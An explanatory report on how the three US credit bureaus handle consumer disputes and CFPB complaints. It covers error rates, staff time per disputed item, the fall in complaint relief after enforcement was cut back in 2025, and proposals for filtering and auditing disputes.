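Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month, and the CFPB called the exchange with suppliers "almost entirely automated". In the vast majority of disputes, Equifax accepted the supplier's answer without review, even if the consumer's documents contradicted it. Its staff did not look at most documents that people uploaded, so even evidence that is easy to understand, such as a receipt for a paid debt, could go unread. Equifax also rejected reliable documents for reasons such as showing only part of an account number, and did not tell people which documents it would accept.

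A debt that Equifax deleted after a successful dispute could reappear on the consumer's credit report. If a collector then sold the debt, the buyer could report it again, and Equifax's software would often treat it as a new entry. Equifax paid a $15 million penalty and agreed to change its process, without admitting or denying the findings.

### How many files contain errors

The best-known estimate is from the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) 2012 report to Congress on 1,001 people who had gone through their credit reports with expert help. About 26% found at least one potentially important error and disputed it. A bureau then changed the reports of 21% of all participants. Credit scores changed for 13% of participants and rose enough to put about 5% in a better risk category. The FTC later contacted 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded, and 84 of them still believed their reports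 were wrong.

These figures depend on the process they are meant to evaluate. If a supplier wrongly confirmed an entry, the 21% left out a real error. If the supplier failed to reply, the bureau may have deleted a true entry, which then counted as an error.

In a 2021 Consumer Reports survey, one in three people reported an error in their credit reports. The survey counted reported errors and didn't track the outcomes of disputes, so it doesn't show that accuracy has got worse since 2012.

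A credit score can be wrong even when every entry in the person's file is correct. For three weeks in 2022, a coding mistake at Equifax lowered the scores of more than 600,000 people by at least 10 points. Their debts and payments were listed correctly, so even a careful reader would have found nothing to dispute.

### Half a minute per item

Clyburn (2022), who chaired a subcommittee of the House of Representatives, obtained staffing figures from the bureaus and set them out in a letter to the CFPB. TransUnion had 171 people working on disputes and complaints in 2021, when consumers disputed 37.9 million items in its files. If each of them worked 2,000 hours a year on nothing else, the time available was

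171 × 2,000 × 3,600 seconds / 37,935,475 items ≈ 32 seconds per item

The table compares the three bureaus. The other two reported their staff hours, so their times per item need no such assumption.

| 2021 | Equifax | Experian | TransUnion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items disputed | 36.2 million | 37.4 million | 37.9 million |
| Staff time per item | 69 seconds | 21 seconds | At most 32 seconds |
| Disputes sent to the data supplier | 62% | 54% | 80% |
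| Disputed entry left unchanged | 52.9% | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| Disputed entry updated | 42.2% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Disputed entry deleted | 5.0% | 4.8% | 23.5% |

Software settles most disputes, and staff spend several minutes on each of the rest. Equifax estimated that its agents spent 12 to 13 minutes on each phone call about a dispute. At that pace, its staff could have handled about 3.4 million of the nearly 14 million disputes it received, roughly a quarter. TransUnion told ProPublica that it has since hired more people but did not say how many.

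Dispute outcomes are weak evidence of how accurate credit reports are. An update may only add last month's payment rather than correct an error. TransUnion deleted about five times as large a share of disputed items as the other bureaus did. This could mean that its reports had more errors, or that it found deletion the cheapest way to end a dispute. If a bureau deletes a debt that someone owes, lenders lose useful information.

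### The fall in relief in 2025

Consumers can also complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the credit bureau and publishes how the bureau says it responded. A complaint ends in "relief" if the credit bureau reports a concrete remedy, usually a correction to the file.

In February 2025, the Trump administration put Russell Vought in charge of the CFPB, and he ordered it to stop nearly all work. The agency later reported in its *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* that it had closed 76% of its supervisory actions. It also dropped a lawsuit against TransUnion over alleged deceptive practices. Equifax had signed its consent order only days before the administration took office, and the consent order remained in force.

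This created something like a natural experiment, which ProPublica analysed in March 2026. Experian granted relief on nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate began to fall in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October. Equifax's rate showed no similar fall. The obvious explanation is that bureaus correct fewer errors when they no longer fear the regulator.

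Earlier events lend this some support. Clyburn noted that, across the three bureaus, the share of complaints that ended in relief had fallen from about 25% in 2019 to 4.1% in 2021. The CFPB publicly criticised the bureaus in January 2022, and the share then rose over the next few years.

### Could a flood of complaints explain it?

The bureaus say many complaints are illegitimate and credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative entries, file a large number of them. Complaints of all kinds to the CFPB rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting complaints rose to about 2.8 times their average monthly level in the previous two years. By mid-2025, all three bureaus were taking more than 50 days on average to respond, so the increase did strain them.

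But the extra complaints cannot account for Experian's figures, even if all of them were worthless. If Experian had treated the others as before, 2.8 times as many complaints would have reduced a relief rate of 20% to about 7%. To reach 1%, Experian would have needed 20 times as many. Equifax faced much the same increase, since one online form lets people complain about several companies at once.

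TransUnion's published rate fell by half, a drop small enough that worthless complaints could explain it. TransUnion says it began sending third-party complaints that lacked enough documentation to an internal channel, which would also lower the rate.

Experian may also have changed what it counted as relief. In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB said that companies had defined relief differently. According to its annual report, when companies chose the wrong category, they most often recorded "explanation" for people who had received relief. Some of the fall in Experian's reported relief could therefore be a change in bookkeeping that didn't affect anyone's credit file.

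According to the CFPB's statement, the three bureaus also granted relief on 2.1 million complaints in total in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. This is compatible with ProPublica's findings. If each bureau received a third of the 5.1 million complaints about them, and Experian granted almost no relief, the other two must have granted it on about 61% of their complaints. What happened to a complaint depended heavily on which bureau received it. One Texan complained to all three about a fraudulent account, and only Equifax provided relief.

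### What the comparison shows about enforcement

The comparison involves only three companies, and Equifax already differed from the others before 2025. It spent three times as many staff hours on disputes as Experian. In May 2022, it also adopted a policy of treating every complaint received through the CFPB as coming from the consumer or an authorised representative. That policy alone might have kept its relief rate up when the others became more suspicious. The consent order does not specifically mention complaints to the CFPB, and it gave Equifax about a year to make many of the changes.

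Relief fell at the other two bureaus even though they also faced legal pressure. The CFPB sued Experian in January 2025 over its handling of disputes, and the agency's *Experian Information Solutions, Inc* describes the case as still in the evidence-gathering stage. Experian denies the allegations. TransUnion was under its own consent order until November 2025, but that order mainly concerned credit freezes, which block lenders from seeing a file.

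The loss of enforcement probably contributed to the fall, most clearly at Experian, where the flood explains the least. The number of real errors that went uncorrected as a result is unknown. Between 2019 and 2021, relief on complaints collapsed, while the results of disputes filed directly with the bureaus barely changed. There were at least 22 times as many direct disputes as complaints. An auditor could settle the question by taking a random sample of complaints from 2024 and 2025 and checking the consumers' evidence against their files.

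### New conditions for complaining

Since February 2026, the CFPB has told people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* says they must wait until the dispute is over or 45 days have passed. Giving the credit bureau a chance to correct its own mistake seems reasonable, but the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* reports that the CFPB will stop processing a complaint if the credit bureau says there was no earlier dispute.

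The bureaus are unreliable sources on whether a consumer has already filed a dispute. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of consumers said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the bureau. Experian confirmed an earlier dispute at about the same rate, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of complaints and TransUnion in about 30%. If TransUnion's answers decided which complaints could proceed, around two-thirds of the people who said they had disputed first would be turned away. Some of them may be mistaken, but the consent order found that Equifax's records of past disputes were scattered across several systems. Under a better rule, each consumer would get a receipt number when she files a dispute and could complain by entering it.

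In June 2026 the CFPB also announced that people who create an online account must verify an email address and a mobile number. It issued a manual that standardises what counts as relief. The manual should make the bureaus easier to compare, but it will make it harder to tell whether relief recovers, because older figures are based on different definitions.

The Equifax order still appears to be in force. *CFPB Enforcement Actions Dismissed or Terminated Under Trump's CFPB* (2026), a memo dated 13 July from Protect Borrowers, Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, does not list it among the weakened or abandoned orders, and lists the Experian suit as active.

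### Filtering mass-produced disputes

The CFPB blames part of the growth in complaints on language models and AI agents, which can write and submit them in bulk. Its December 2025 report also lists credit repair firms, social media advice and people who complain repeatedly as causes, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Between 2019 and 2021, credit bureaus discarded at least 13.8 million disputes without investigation because they suspected an unauthorised third party was involved. Equifax looked for identical wording from the same postal area, Experian for similar ink and fonts, and TransUnion for matching envelopes. The CFPB found that bureaus had dismissed legitimate complaints that used the template letters it offers consumers.

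AI makes such tests even less useful. A credit repair firm can have a model word each of 10,000 letters differently, while honest people who ask the same chatbot for help may send in letters that look alike. A filter should therefore check who is complaining and what the evidence shows, and ignore the style:

- Confirm with the consumer that she authorised the dispute, through a contact route she chooses. The National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* objects that the new phone and email checks make it harder to get help, so there should be a postal alternative.
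- Merge disputes from the same person about the same entry, unless a later one contains new evidence.
- Send any dispute with a relevant document to a person, even if software wrote the covering letter.
- Tell the consumer why the bureau rejected her dispute and how to fix it.

The bureau can test the filter by having volunteers whose files contain a known error submit disputes. Some would write their own letters, some would use a template and some a chatbot, and the bureau would count how many of each got through. It should also have people investigate a random sample of the disputes the filter discards. A sample of 2,000 is enough to estimate the share of discarded disputes that are valid to within about two percentage points, and would take about 670 hours at 20 minutes each.

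### Who pays, who audits and what they publish

Disputes are free for consumers, so the bureau and the data supplier bear the cost. If TransUnion had spent five minutes on each disputed item in 2021, it would have needed about 1,580 full-time staff, who would have cost roughly $126 million at $40 an hour. It has little commercial reason to spend that much, because its customers are the businesses that buy reports, and the people in its files cannot move to another bureau.

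A regulator could shift some of the cost to suppliers by charging them for errors. But if suppliers paid for every error they admitted, they would have a reason to confirm all disputed data, so the charge should depend on errors that someone else finds. The Equifax order goes some way towards this by requiring Equifax to track how often each supplier gives illogical answers, confirms disputed data or attracts repeat disputes, and to identify persistent offenders whose data it should remove. Removing one careless debt collector's data could correct thousands of files, including those of people who never checked theirs.

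Someone other than the bureau should also check this work. Clyburn asked the CFPB to audit random samples of both completed investigations and discarded disputes. If the CFPB won't, enforcement is left to state attorneys general, the FTC and consumers. The FTC can sue bureaus but has no power to supervise them routinely. Consumers can also sue, as Sheppard did against all three bureaus in January 2026. A lawsuit can force a bureau to examine one file properly, but few people will go to court over a wrong entry.

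Outsiders noticed the fall at Experian only because the CFPB publishes complaint outcomes. The bureaus don't publish outcomes for the disputes they receive directly, and their trade association has asked the CFPB to make the remaining complaints private too. Each bureau should have to report how many disputes it received, discarded, sent to suppliers and had a person review, and how many entries it corrected, deleted or later reinstated. It should count corrections separately from routine updates, and an outside auditor should check a sample of both.
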